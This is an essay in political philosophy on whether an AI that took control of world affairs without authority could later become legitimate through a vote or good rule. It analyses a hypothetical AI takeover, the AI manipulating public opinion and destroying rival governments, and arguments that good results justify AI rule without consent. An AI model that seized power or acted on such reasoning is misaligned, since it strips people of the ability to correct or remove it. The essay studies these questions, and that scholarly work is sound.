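# Whether a governing AI's illegitimate origin can be redeemed by later consent or good rule

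## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

Legitimacy, in political philosophy, is the moral right to rule. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how a ruler gets that right, and whether rulers who began without it can acquire it later. Some conquerors, usurpers and coup leaders went on to govern well, and their subjects came to accept them. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers take seriously the possibility that AI systems will one day seize power over human societies.

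The philosopher David Copp (1999), in *The Idea of a Legitimate State*, illustrates the problem with an invented country called Exemplar. A drug-smuggling cartel overthrows the elected government in a coup and sets up a dictatorship under a new constitution, with its own leading members in the key posts. Before the coup the cartel had no right to impose its will on anybody, and winning did not give it one. It can now issue its demands as statutes, and foreign governments will sooner or later recognise it, but neither fact gives it moral authority over the people of Exemplar.

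But Copp observes that virtually every state owes its existence to events that included some force or fraud, and Exemplar was probably no exception. By the same reasoning, then, almost no state is legitimate. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to explain how a state that began in wrong can become legitimate.

Copp thinks that it can, and he offers a pair of cases. Suppose the smugglers' grandchildren gradually amend the constitution, bring in democracy and give everyone civil rights. It is plausible that their state is by then as legitimate as the one their grandparents destroyed. Suppose instead that a gang captures a legitimate state from behind the scenes, keeps the constitution and bends it to its own ends. That state has plausibly lost its legitimacy, clean origin and all. If both verdicts are right, origin alone does not settle the matter. But the grandchildren's case leaves open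 what does the work, since everything that might help arrives at once: time passes, the founders die, government improves, and people get a vote and with it a way to remove their rulers. (Copp's own answer appeals to a society's need for some state or other.)

### The running case

Suppose that in year 0 a company's AI system takes control of world affairs without authority from anyone. It is then a governing AI, meaning one that makes and enforces binding decisions over human societies, in this case all of them. It rules well. In year 30 the world votes on its rule, and 90 per cent of voters approve. Does it now have the right to rule? If so, did it gain that right on the day of the vote or at some earlier moment that nobody noticed?

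Much depends on how the AI took power. Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes people who use AI systems to seize power for themselves from AI systems that seize it on their own, and the same distinction applies to the running case. If the AI acted alone, no human ordered the takeover, though humans did build the system. If the developer ordered it, the case is closest to Copp's cartel, and one has to ask whether the founders are still giving orders in year 30. If they are, they are the real rulers and the AI is their instrument. If a government ordered it, that government would have had some authority over its own citizens but none over anyone else.

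The hardest case is one in which the AI seized power to stop a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war. Copp illustrates how a weightier consideration can override a right without eliminating it. I have a right that you stay out of my house, but if a grizzly bear is chasing you and my door is your only hope, you may break it down. An emergency might likewise permit an AI to seize power, but it is much less clear that it permits the AI to stay in power for thirty years.

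### Belief in a right, and the right itself

Even the 90 per cent vote does not settle the case. In *Legitimacy in a Bastard Kingdom*, Arthur Isak Applbaum distinguishes people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule from the ruler's actually having that right. He calls the belief descriptive legitimacy; a plainer name is perceived legitimacy. After the disputed American election of 2000, a newspaper ran the headline "Bush Has Legitimacy, But It's Fragile" over a poll in which 52 per cent said that he had won legitimately. Their belief had to be about something other than itself. If legitimacy simply meant that most people believe in it, Applbaum points out, a citizen who took the pollster's call could only have answered that she had not seen the results yet.

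Applbaum rejects the view that widespread belief, whatever it is about, confers the right to rule, though he grants that the view is coherent. In most cultures for most of history, women believed that their husbands had legitimate authority over them, but their belief did not give husbands that authority. Belief is also different from consent. Applbaum imagines an English subject under James I who has learned that kings answer to God alone. She believes in the king's right to rule but has not consented to it, and she would refuse if she thought her consent mattered.

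A yes vote in year 30 could therefore express any of three things, all counted the same way. One voter may be reporting her belief that the AI is entitled to rule, another may be giving consent, and a third may be acquiescing, or going along without protest because she sees no point in doing anything else.

Not everyone separates belief in legitimacy from the right to rule so sharply. The political theorist David Beetham, whose position the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* summarises, holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of its subjects' own beliefs; their approval alone is not enough. This is a real alternative to Applbaum's view, but it helps less than one might expect with an AI, because the answer then depends on where those beliefs came from.

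### A government worth having, and a government with a right

A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, distinguishes justifying the state from showing that a particular state is legitimate, and this distinction matters most for assessing the AI's good record. Justifying the state, in his sense, means answering the anarchist by showing that some feasible kind of state is morally acceptable and better than having none. Showing that a particular state is legitimate means showing that it holds a right over particular people, which he defines as the right to be the only body that imposes binding duties on them, to have them comply, and to use coercion if they do not.

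Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm may be efficient, generous and useful, its clients may be delighted with it, and its existence may be a good thing. None of this gives it a right to have you as a client or to bill you for services you never ordered. Similarly, thirty years of peace might show that a governing AI is worth having without explaining why this AI may command you.

Many philosophers deny that there is a gap here. Immanuel Kant held that people have a duty to leave the lawless condition and live under common coercive laws, and he thought this duty bound them to the state they actually live in. Simmons answers that a duty to enter some civil society does not obviously imply a duty to obey the one you happen to live in. His answer has some force against a governing AI, because an argument for world government does not by itself show that this particular AI should govern.

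Philosophers also disagree about how much a right to rule includes. Copp doubts that even a good state is owed obedience in the way a creditor is owed repayment. On his account, a legitimate state may make and enforce laws within a certain sphere, and it has the power to give residents a duty to comply by enacting a morally innocent law, though weightier considerations can override that duty. It also has a right to control its borders, a claim against interference by other states, and an immunity that prevents other states and individuals from extinguishing any of these rights. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign states to keep out, and Copp notes that a global state's border right would apply only to extraterrestrials. That leaves the relation between the ruler and each person under it, which is where the founding wrong lies.

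### By the people and for the people

Political scientists usually use a different pair of terms for this question, input and output legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) explains them through Abraham Lincoln's formula. Government *by* the people has input legitimacy because its binding decisions start from the authentic preferences of the governed. Government *for* the people has output legitimacy because its decisions serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone, through markets or by voluntary cooperation. For its first thirty years, the governing AI has plenty of output legitimacy and almost no input legitimacy. The vote then gives it some input legitimacy all at once.

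Two of Scharpf's requirements make the AI's position weaker than this suggests. For him, output legitimacy requires both good results and arrangements that stop rulers from abusing their power, such as guaranteed individual rights, independent courts and office-holders who answer to an electorate. An AI that rules well because it wants to, with nothing to stop it from ruling badly, provides only the good results. He also argues that a majority's vote binds the minority only where both see themselves as members of one community and can trust each other's goodwill. It is at least doubtful that all of humanity is such a community, and the dissenting tenth would number in the hundreds of millions.

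A defender of the AI could reply by citing Scharpf's later essay on the euro crisis, *Die Euro-Rettung als Demokratieproblem* (2013). In it he says that on reflection he would give output legitimacy priority, because only service to the common good and to justice can excuse coercion. But he still wants a way to dismiss the ruler, and he calls free elections, which can end a government's mandate long before a revolution does, the most important safeguard of output legitimacy.

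### Three questions that come apart

The question "Is the AI's rule legitimate?" often combines three separate questions: whether people may resist it now, whether it has a right to be obeyed, and whether what the founders did is still wrong.

In year 1, the AI has no more right to obedience than the cartel had on the morning after its coup. But if power, food and medicine already depend on the AI, and an uprising would fail and kill a great many people, then people ought not to rise up. Simmons's view allows for this conclusion. On the version he prefers, people have moral reason not to undermine a state because it is of a justified kind, even where they owe it no obedience.

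Even if the AI has acquired the right by year 30, resistance may still be permissible. Copp compares citizens to people at sea in a leaky boat. They have no other boat to move to, so they have strong reasons to follow the captain's orders, but if he is incompetent and unjust, they might be justified overall in a mutiny. He allows that people might even be justified in replacing the government of a legitimate state by unconstitutional means. Applbaum goes further and includes neither a duty to obey nor an immunity from interference in his concept of legitimacy, partly because he wants to leave room for civil disobedience against a legitimate authority.

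Whether the founders did wrong is a separate question from whether the AI is legitimate now. Copp concludes that most states began unjustly and that this does not make them illegitimate today, but their present legitimacy does not make their beginnings just. If the developer's executives ordered the takeover, a court could convict them in year 31 under the AI's own laws without casting doubt on those laws. That would be odd but not contradictory. Conversely, in the catastrophe variant, one might decide that nobody did wrong in year 0 and still find that the AI has no right to be obeyed decades later, just as being right to break down a door does not make someone the owner of the house. Arguments that rebellion would be reckless, or that the founders deserve forgiveness, do not by themselves establish whether people have a duty to obey the AI.

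### Why ask this about AI

Human usurpers raise all of these questions, but an AI ruler might differ from them in ways that affect the answers. First, it might be irresistible. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain great power, though his own guess is that they will not seek it insatiably. He describes systems that control crucial military and economic functions and can escape any pressure to take account of human interests. Second, an AI ruler might not die, because software can move to new hardware. The AI that seized power might then never give way to later rulers like the smugglers' grandchildren. Third, it might shape the opinions of the people who judge it. Bales notes that AI systems could exercise power by influencing what humans believe and prefer. Simmons had already complained, with human rulers in mind, that people often come to feel obligated to whoever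 wields irresistible power over them, and that if believing a state legitimate were enough to make it so, a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination. Human tyrants have managed some of this, but only for a time.

### Four views

One view, which descends from John Locke and which Simmons defends in a strict form, holds that only the free consent of the governed can cure a wrongful founding. Another holds that good rule is enough. Joseph Raz, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, holds that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. A third view, which Jeremy Waldron calls supersession, holds that time and changed circumstances can cancel the founding wrong, so that an arrangement that began as an injustice becomes just. A fourth holds that people must be able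 to correct and remove the ruler, because a ruler with uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives dominates them even if it never uses that power.

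## The view that only the consent of the governed can cure a wrongful founding

The English philosopher John Locke denied that force alone could give anyone a right to rule. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he imagines a robber who breaks into his house, holds a dagger to his throat and makes him sign away his estate. The signed deed does not make the robber the owner, and Locke thinks an unjust conqueror has no better title, however many followers he brings. From the sixteenth century to the twentieth, however, European law treated conquest as a valid way to acquire territory and subjects, as Winter explains in *Conquest*.

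Locke argues that anyone who defends a conqueror by saying that the conquered usually do agree, if only by surrendering, has already conceded that the conqueror needs their consent. He says that a promise made at sword-point does not bind at all, just as a man who hands his own purse to a thief with a pistol has not made the thief a gift.

Locke grants slightly more to a conqueror with a just cause. Someone who defeats an unjust aggressor gains power over those who joined in the aggression and may claim reparations, but he gains no right to govern bystanders, or even the aggressors' children. In the version of the running case where the AI seizes power to stop a nuclear war, it would, on Locke's principles, gain power over the people who were about to launch the missiles. It could perhaps recover its costs, but it would have no right to govern anyone else.

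Locke also denies that a conqueror's title improves as the conquered die off. In section 192, he holds that their descendants keep the right to throw off the government until their rulers give them one that they willingly accept. His example is the Greek Christians, who had by then lived under Ottoman rule for more than two centuries. For acceptance to be free, he says, people must be fully at liberty to choose their government and governors, or at least live under standing laws to which they or their representatives have freely agreed, and nobody may take their property without their consent.

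So a wrongful founding can be cured. Locke writes in his chapter on usurpation, included in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise, Chapters 16–19*, that a usurper has no title "till the people are both at liberty to consent, and have actually consented". In the running case, the 90 per cent vote bears on whether the people actually consented, but not on whether they were at liberty to do so.

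### Why good rule is not enough

Locke's argument starts from the wrong done in conquest, but Simmons argues that even a state with a spotless history needs consent. He distinguishes generic from transactional evaluations of a state. A generic evaluation concerns the state's virtues and what it achieves for people as a whole. A transactional evaluation concerns its dealings with one particular person, such as whether she consented to it or took benefits from it, and whether it has violated her rights. A right to rule is a right over particular people, so anyone who wants to derive it from a good generic evaluation has to explain why a good state may bind any particular person.

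Simmons replies that the link cannot be a general duty to promote justice and happiness, because that duty would require you to support all just states. It would give you no more reason to pay taxes to your own state than to send money to a needier one elsewhere. The link cannot be residence either. Living on the state's land cannot oblige you to accept its rules, because the state's claim to the land depends on its already having authority over the people who live there.

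Simmons grants that people who benefit significantly from a just state may owe it something special, but any such obligation would come from their dealings with the state, not from its being just. He also doubts that benefits nobody asked for can give a state the right to issue orders, any more than they can give a business the right to bill you.

That leaves something the person has done, and Simmons thinks it has to be free and informed consent. The consent may be foolish, but it has to be to a morally acceptable arrangement, because nobody can bind herself to an immoral one. Even in this view, then, good rule is a condition the AI must meet before anyone's consent to it can count.

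I find most of this persuasive when applied to ordinary states, but less so when applied to a ruler of the whole world. If there is only one government, a general duty to support just governments does pick it out. Simmons can still say that supporting a government is different from obeying it. But he also allows that people can owe a state obedience without having had dealings with it, if membership in a state is the only way to fulfil their other moral duties. He thinks people in ordinary states can usually fulfil those duties in other ways, such as by helping the needy privately. Under an AI that controlled all food, medicine and courts, perhaps nobody could help anyone except through the AI. The exception would then apply, and the AI would have a right to obedience without anyone's consent.

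Something seems wrong with this result, since the AI itself brought about the situation in which people cannot do their duty without it.

### Laundering

Li (2024), in *Justifying the State, Individual Uptake, and Territorial Annexation*, uses annexation to explain what is wrong with the idea that a state can justify its power over people simply by benefiting them. Suppose a state annexes its neighbour by force and then provides good roads, hospitals and courts. If those benefits are enough to justify its power, the state has made up for its own aggression without the annexed people having any say, which Li calls whitewashing.

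He grants that some colonial regimes improved public safety and ended cruel practices. But he argues that the coloniser is not entitled to cite these benefits in its own defence, because it could provide them only by displacing whatever was there before. In his view, letting a wrongdoer control the process that clears its name makes the original wrong worse and encourages others to seize land first and justify themselves later. He concludes that the annexed people should have the final say.

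Li argues that compensation from the annexing state cannot replace consent, because the state would still control the scheme and still profit from its wrong, though at a higher price. He compares compensation to an apology, which cannot reconcile two people unless the injured one accepts it. But he rejects a rule that conquest can never be put right, because it would reopen many borders that everyone now treats as settled.

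This argument has a gap. If the problem is that the wrongdoer judges its own case, an impartial court would also solve it, and the annexed people would not have to decide anything. This objection is serious for annexations in a world of many states, but weaker for a governing AI, because every court on Earth would be under its rule.

For Simmons, a state without consent may still be worth having, but Li thinks that a state which gained its power wrongfully needs people's acceptance even to justify its use of force. A monopoly of force burdens people whether or not they owe it obedience, since it closes off some ways of life and keeps out rival governments that might have suited them better. After thirty years of good rule, Simmons could say that the AI deserves support but not obedience, while Li would say that its coercion is still unjustified until the people it took over accept its rule.

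### What the vote would have to be

The vote in year 30 would first have to offer a real choice. People would need to know what would happen if the AI lost, and have reason to believe that it would give up power. Whether anyone can freely consent to a ruler this powerful is a hard question, but a vote held without that assurance clearly fails Locke's test.

Li also argues that the AI could not run the vote. If it picked the date, worded the question, supplied the information and counted the ballots, it would control the process meant to legitimize its rule, just as the annexing state does. Even holding the vote in year 30 is suspect, because many people who were adults during the takeover would be dead by then. Conquerors have long used formalities that only look like dealings with their subjects. Before attacking, Spanish conquistadors had to read out the Requerimiento, a 1513 document that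 told indigenous Americans what they owed the Spanish Crown. Winter notes that they read it in Spanish, often at night, to sleeping villages.

The 90 per cent who voted yes may not be able to consent for the people who voted no. Locke lets majorities bind minorities, but only within a community that every member has already agreed to join. If humanity has never formed such a community, the 90 per cent can consent only for themselves. Simmons reaches a similar result, because on his account a state is either fully legitimate or fully illegitimate with respect to each individual. The AI would have a right to rule only the people who consented, even if the others lived on the same street.

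So the consent view seems to call for something more like enrolment than a referendum. Simmons suggests that existing states could make membership more voluntary by offering several classes of citizenship, a status for residents who are not citizens, better information and a more formal process of choice. People who declined would have fewer political duties and receive fewer political benefits, but they would still have to respect other people's rights, as everyone must. A governing AI could presumably offer similar terms. Refusing to do so would be a reason to doubt that it wanted consent at all.

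New adults would need to be asked for their consent, but the original voters would not need to vote again. Locke thinks that a parent cannot bind a child, and that each person consents separately on coming of age. If the voting age is 18, then without another vote nobody under 48 will have had a say by year 60. Locke also thinks that someone who has expressly consented is bound for good unless the government dissolves or formally releases him. That commitment is alarming when the ruler never dies. Simmons's reading of Locke softens it a little, since the ruler must keep to the terms on which people consented.

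Li imagines someone born ten years after an annexation, into a people who still avoid the new state's courts and settle quarrels through their own leaders. In Li's view, the injustice persists for those who refuse to take part. Even if a whole generation accepts the state, a later one may rediscover the grievance and withdraw its acceptance, because one generation does not clearly bind the next. The state therefore has a continuing responsibility to win people's acceptance. I think Li is right about those born after the annexation. I find it harder to believe that a grievance can revive at any time, however generous the state's terms, because a state could then never finish making amends.

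### Asking before building

If consent is this difficult to obtain after a takeover, it makes sense to ask for it beforehand, while people can still say no. Some opponents of superintelligence (AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks) make a related demand. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. The prohibition would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed.

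The second condition matters here because scientists might agree that a superintelligence was safe while the public still did not want it, and the statement would then keep the prohibition in place. Not every signatory stresses public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell describing the statement as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

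Aguirre adds that the institute did ask people, and that they found it unacceptable. The institute polled only Americans, of whom 64 per cent said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. The first figure is good evidence that people want safety first, but it does not show whether they would agree to a superintelligence that was safe.

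Public buy-in is also much weaker than the consent Locke and Simmons describe. The one-sentence statement includes no threshold for how many people must agree and no way to find out whether they do. And agreeing that a company may build a system is different from agreeing to be governed by it. Even if every person on Earth had approved the development of the AI in the running case, its seizure of power in year 0 would still have been unauthorised.

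### Almost no state passes

The main objection to the consent view is that it makes nearly every state illegitimate, because most people never chose the state they live in. Simmons accepts that no existing state is legitimate, even with respect to a majority of its subjects.

He finds this tolerable because much less follows from it than one might fear. An illegitimate state can still be decent and deserve support, though some are hopelessly evil. People who owe their state no obedience still have their ordinary moral duties. A government may also do whatever anyone may do. Simmons says even the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists, because anybody may restrain a rapist. The standard is still useful because states can be more or less legitimate, depending on how close they come to a voluntary association.

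Critics of this view draw on Immanuel Kant, who thought that people owe it to their neighbours to leave the lawless condition, because anyone who stays in it makes the neighbours' rights insecure. If he is right, membership in a state was never optional, and it makes no sense to complain that nobody chose it. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel holds that subjection to a political system cannot be made voluntary, and that people who seek legitimacy are trying to realise some of the values of voluntary participation anyway. Simmons replies that states could make membership far more voluntary than it is, and that philosophers who profess the ideal of voluntary membership show little interest in pursuing it.

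Simmons answers Kant that a state can protect its willing members without making everyone join. That is plausible if only a few people opt out. If so many opt out that the state collapses, Simmons is prepared to say that it had no right to save itself by coercing the unwilling. I suspect most of his critics would reject that conclusion, since the people who had relied on the state's protection would lose it through no fault of their own.

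The objection also makes the consent view less useful against a governing AI. If no government has a right to rule, the AI's defenders can say that it has no less right than France does, and a better record. Simmons can still compare the two by how voluntary they are. An AI that simply ruled well for thirty years would compare badly, since people can at least emigrate from France. But an AI that let people decline membership and live largely free of its commands might do better than any existing state.

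## The view that good rule is enough

Some philosophers think that a ruler can earn the right to rule by governing well, whether or not anyone consented. Simmons objected by asking how a state's virtues could bind any particular person. David Copp, Joseph Raz and Allen Buchanan offer different answers, and they disagree about the running case, partly because they differ widely on how good the rule has to be.

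### When only the usurper is left

Copp agrees with Simmons that providing benefits does not by itself give a state the right to rule. Being just is not enough either, because a neighbouring state might serve justice equally well, and the argument from justice gives no reason why the neighbour should not take over.

Copp bases his solution on his general theory of morality, which holds that a moral rule is justified if a society meets its basic needs better when its members share that rule. Those needs include the survival of its population, internal harmony and peace with its neighbours. Societies need law to meet them, and therefore need states. Laws only help if people obey them, and enforcement is expensive, so a society does better if its members believe they have a duty to obey morally innocent laws, and this justifies the duty. Similar reasoning gives the state a right to enforce those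 laws and gives other states a duty not to interfere.

None of this depends on the merits of a particular state, so Copp presumes that every existing state is legitimate. A state loses that status only if it serves its society so badly that, for example, people would do better to recognise no duty to obey any of its laws. He thinks conditions would have to be very bad for that to be true, and that even in Nazi Germany people had a duty to obey the innocent laws.

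While the old state of Exemplar survives underground as a viable alternative, the drug cartel's state is illegitimate, and even the smugglers still have a duty to obey Exemplar's laws. Once Exemplar no longer exists and the cartel controls the territory, only the cartel's state can serve the society's needs. It then becomes legitimate, and Copp says this could happen very quickly. The grandchildren's reforms would make the state more just, but it would have been legitimate long before they were born.

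By this reasoning, the AI might be legitimate by year 1, so the vote in year 30 would come too late to matter. The AI's excellent record would hardly matter either, since a mediocre one would have been enough.

Copp makes one qualification that counts against the AI. He doubts that a large society made up of smaller ones, such as European society, needs its own state when its parts already have states. The same seems true of humanity, which would need the AI to govern it only after the AI had dismantled the independent national states.

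This gives a usurping AI a motive to destroy every alternative, including any exiled cabinet or hidden court that could restart the old state, because its survival would delay the AI's legitimacy. Copp holds that nobody can extinguish a legitimate state's right to rule, but the cartel gets the same result by destroying the state that holds the right. Many legal systems bar a murderer from inheriting from his victim, and Copp has no equivalent rule for states.

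He could reply that the destruction remains unjust, and that the people left behind need a government no matter who caused the need. That is a good reason to obey the AI while nothing else can govern, but a much weaker reason to let it stop people from building an alternative.

### Doing better by obeying

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls his account the service conception of authority because he thinks the role of authorities is to help people do what they already have reason to do. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that one person normally has authority over another if the second would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first person's directives as binding than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

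Raz's answer to Simmons is that a particular person's own reasons connect her to a good authority. Suppose a driver has reason to avoid accidents, and will have fewer if she keeps to the speed limits than if she judges every bend for herself. Then whoever sets the limits has authority over her on how fast to drive, and she should follow the limits instead of weighing them against her own estimate of a safe speed.

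Raz later made explicit a second requirement, the independence condition, which is that the matter be one where it is better to get things right than to decide for oneself. A matchmaker might reliably arrange happier marriages than people arrange for themselves, but most of us would deny that this gives her the right to order anyone to marry.

For Raz, authority therefore varies from person to person and from subject to subject. A government might have authority over most people about the safety of medicines, but none over an expert pharmacologist. A governing AI that knew more than every expert would satisfy the normal justification thesis for almost everyone on almost everything, so the independence condition would be the main limit on its authority.

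Raz does not list the matters that people should decide for themselves. Friendship and religion are plausible candidates, but it is harder to say whether a people's choice of its own laws is another. If it is, the AI might have authority to run a vaccination campaign but not to write a constitution. Otherwise, the AI could have authority over almost everything.

Neither condition refers to how a ruler gained power. Raz also thinks that political authority requires effective power, because governments do much of their good by coordinating people, and they can't coordinate people who ignore them. The AI could therefore gain authority over air traffic within days of the takeover, as the governments it displaced lost theirs.

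As stated, the thesis also compares obeying the ruler with relying on one's own judgment. It does not compare the ruler with its predecessor, so a usurper could pass the test while governing worse than the government it overthrew. Raz does require people to be able to tell whether a ruler meets the conditions, which would be difficult if the ruler were far more intelligent than they are.

### Protecting basic rights

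Buchanan, in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002), holds that a ruler is legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power. To be justified, it must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone it rules, and must do so by means that respect those rights. He separates this from the question of whether people owe the ruler obedience, which he considers less important. If the AI passed his test, it would have a right to make and enforce laws but not necessarily the right to obedience that Simmons has in mind.

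An AI that ruled well for thirty years would easily meet the standard for protecting rights. But Buchanan adds that where the institutions for democracy are available, only a democratic government is legitimate, because undemocratic political power is hard to reconcile with the equality of persons. An AI that can run the world can presumably organise elections. One vote in thirty years would not make its government democratic, so on this account the government would probably still be illegitimate.

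In his work on when states should recognise one another, Buchanan also excludes usurpers, meaning those who gain power by wrongly displacing a legitimate government. Under that rule, the AI in the running case would be a usurper in Norway but perhaps not in a country where it had overthrown a murderous dictatorship. Buchanan therefore only partly accepts the view that good rule is enough. He thinks good results are necessary, but sufficient only where democracy is out of reach and no legitimate government has been displaced.

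### Ruling by what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an aim for a very powerful AI. He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. If you know the diamond is in box B, you serve Fred better by giving him box B.

Yudkowsky extends this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict or where the prediction is too uncertain. He meant this as a starting point that could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored something else. He designed it partly to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who programs the AI.

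Yudkowsky offers this as a proposal about what an AI should pursue, not as a theory of legitimacy. But it would blur Scharpf's distinction between input and output legitimacy, because decisions would start from people's preferences, which the AI would calculate without asking anyone. Locke and Simmons would reply that a person has not agreed to something just because she would agree to it after ideal reflection. Fred can open the box and see that he has his diamond, but someone whose wishes the AI has extrapolated a long way might not recognise the result as anything she wanted.

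A more recent essay, *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), goes further and argues that AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonym of Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, and the essay gives his personal view. He thinks AIs could be more virtuous than people, better at hard decisions, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change. He wants them to follow moral arguments wherever these lead, because he expects that our society, like earlier ones, is making serious moral mistakes. He thinks the AIs should act on objective moral truths if there are any, and otherwise pursue a compromise among the values people would hold on reflection.

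Adelstein defends a deliberate handover, with conditions. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming, and they should have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company, before taking on larger ones. Their values should be stable but open to revision. If the handover comes early, he would prefer a legal process for humans to take power back.

But one of his arguments would also help justify rule by an AI that had seized power. Responding to the worry that a handover disenfranchises humans, he says it is plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for the decisions it produces. Most voters know little about what they vote on, and nobody thinks that people who know nothing about cancer need a say in which treatments doctors develop. If participation has only that value, the main thing wrong with an unauthorised takeover by a wise AI is that nobody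 had tested the AI first, and that objection would be much weaker after thirty years of good rule.

One commenter on the essay in Forethought's newsletter asked whether an AI that found human values to be mistaken would have a reason to take control, with or without our consent. Another argued that a company could build a virtuous AI, wait for people to hand over power, and then rewrite it. Adelstein replied that AIs under a company's influence would presumably not be virtuous, and that he supports a handover only to AIs that are. That answers the objection in principle, but it makes his case depend on a guarantee that the AI will stay virtuous, which thirty years of good rule would not provide if the developer could still rewrite the AI.

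### What makes the AI boss?

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them authority. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat, but you can still ask what makes her your boss. Estlund calls the step from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

He thinks that power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable (in his terms, "qualified") point of view. Rule by the wise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who is wise. This objection works well against human experts, whose education and class may bias them in ways nobody has detected. It is less clear that it works against an AI with thirty years of success, because by then it might be unreasonable to doubt that the AI is better at preventing famines. People could still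 reasonably doubt its judgment about how much liberty to trade for safety, and a record of preventing famines would not settle that.

Estlund does not think authority always requires actual consent. Suppose a plane crashes and a flight attendant orders an able passenger to help the injured. If it would be wrong for him to refuse to put himself under her direction, Estlund holds that she has authority over him even if he refuses. An AI that seized power to stop a nuclear war could claim authority on similar grounds while the missiles were being readied. To make the same claim after 30 years in power, it would have to show that it is still wrong for people to prefer another decent government.

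Richard Arneson rejects Estlund's approach. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy* (2003), he argues that democracy is legitimate only because, and only where, it produces better results than the alternatives. A vote is a small share of power over other people, and he thinks nobody has a basic right to such power. If 90 per cent of voters impose their choice on the other 10 per cent, the minority can also ask what makes the majority boss. Arneson thinks the only good answer is that majority rule better serves everyone's rights and interests. The same reasoning would support rule by an AI if it served them better still.

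Estlund can reply that when everyone has an equal vote, nobody has to accept that someone else is fitter to rule. But he argues that fairness cannot be the whole case for democracy, because tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally. He requires democratic procedures to do better than chance. He and Arneson therefore both think results matter, and they disagree about whether the best results are enough when some reasonable people cannot accept the ruler who produces them.

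Arneson is right that majorities also have to justify their power. But someone who loses a vote can try to persuade her neighbours before the next one, where they all have an equal say. Under the AI, even if she were right and persuaded everyone she knew, the AI would still decide. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, an article in *Political Studies*, also concludes that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI systems would damage political legitimacy.

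### How people weigh process and results

Surveys can show whether people care only about results, though not who has the right to rule. The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that most people have little interest in taking part in politics as long as things go well. If they were right, a benevolent AI would be taking away a role in politics that few people wanted.

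In *Why it's not just about the outcome*, Strebel, Kübler and Marcinkowski (2018) tested this claim in an experiment with 5,000 people in eight metropolitan areas of France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Each person chose three times between two imaginary commissions that would plan a new underground line. The commissions varied at random in how their members were selected, how open they were, how far they overran their budget, how they made decisions, and whether local authorities had to approve those decisions.

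Results mattered most to people, who were almost 20 percentage points more likely to choose a commission that overspent by 0–10 per cent than one that overspent by 20–30 per cent. They also preferred elected members to experts or local officials, and open proceedings to closed ones, but these effects were smaller. According to the stealth democracy argument, people will care more about process when performance is poor, but Strebel and colleagues found no evidence of this.

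People did care somewhat more about who sat on a commission if it could act without anyone else's approval. *The importance of input and output legitimacy in democratic governance*, the journal article on the experiment, states that democratic input matters more when a body has more formal authority. A governing AI would have more formal authority than any body in history. An underground line is very different from a world government, but the finding gives no support to the idea that people would stop wanting a say because the AI performed well.

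Experiments on AI decision-making point the same way. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, built on an experiment that two of them ran in 2019, in which 572 members of a non-representative German online panel read about how the European Union sets its budget. Some read that politicians decide, some that an AI system decides alone, and some that politicians approve an AI's proposals. All saw the same chart of how the money was divided.

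On five-point scales, people who read that the AI decided alone rated citizens' chance to participate about half a point lower than those who read that politicians decided. They also rated the process about a third of a point lower for fairness and related qualities. They liked the budget itself less, again by about a third of a point, even though the money was divided identically. When politicians had the final say over the AI's proposals, ratings matched those for politicians alone on everything except participation. People's judgment of an AI's results may therefore depend partly on who they think made the decision, which is a problem for the view that good results are enough to win acceptance.

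The newer experiment surveyed 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022, during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Participants read about a plan in which either a citizens' council or an AI proposed sites for wind turbines, and the regional authority had to approve them. The AI version scored about a quarter of a point lower on participation, with no detectable difference in the fairness of the process or in the results. Lünich and colleagues caution that the gap may reflect the appeal of a citizens' council more than any dislike of AI. The study also did not test an AI that decides alone, so it cannot confirm the most relevant finding from 2019.

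Half of the participants also read a government minister's warning that energy had become a weapon. The warning did not make them more willing to accept the AI version. This is only weak evidence against the idea that an emergency makes people more willing to accept rule by AI, because many participants already saw energy as a security issue.

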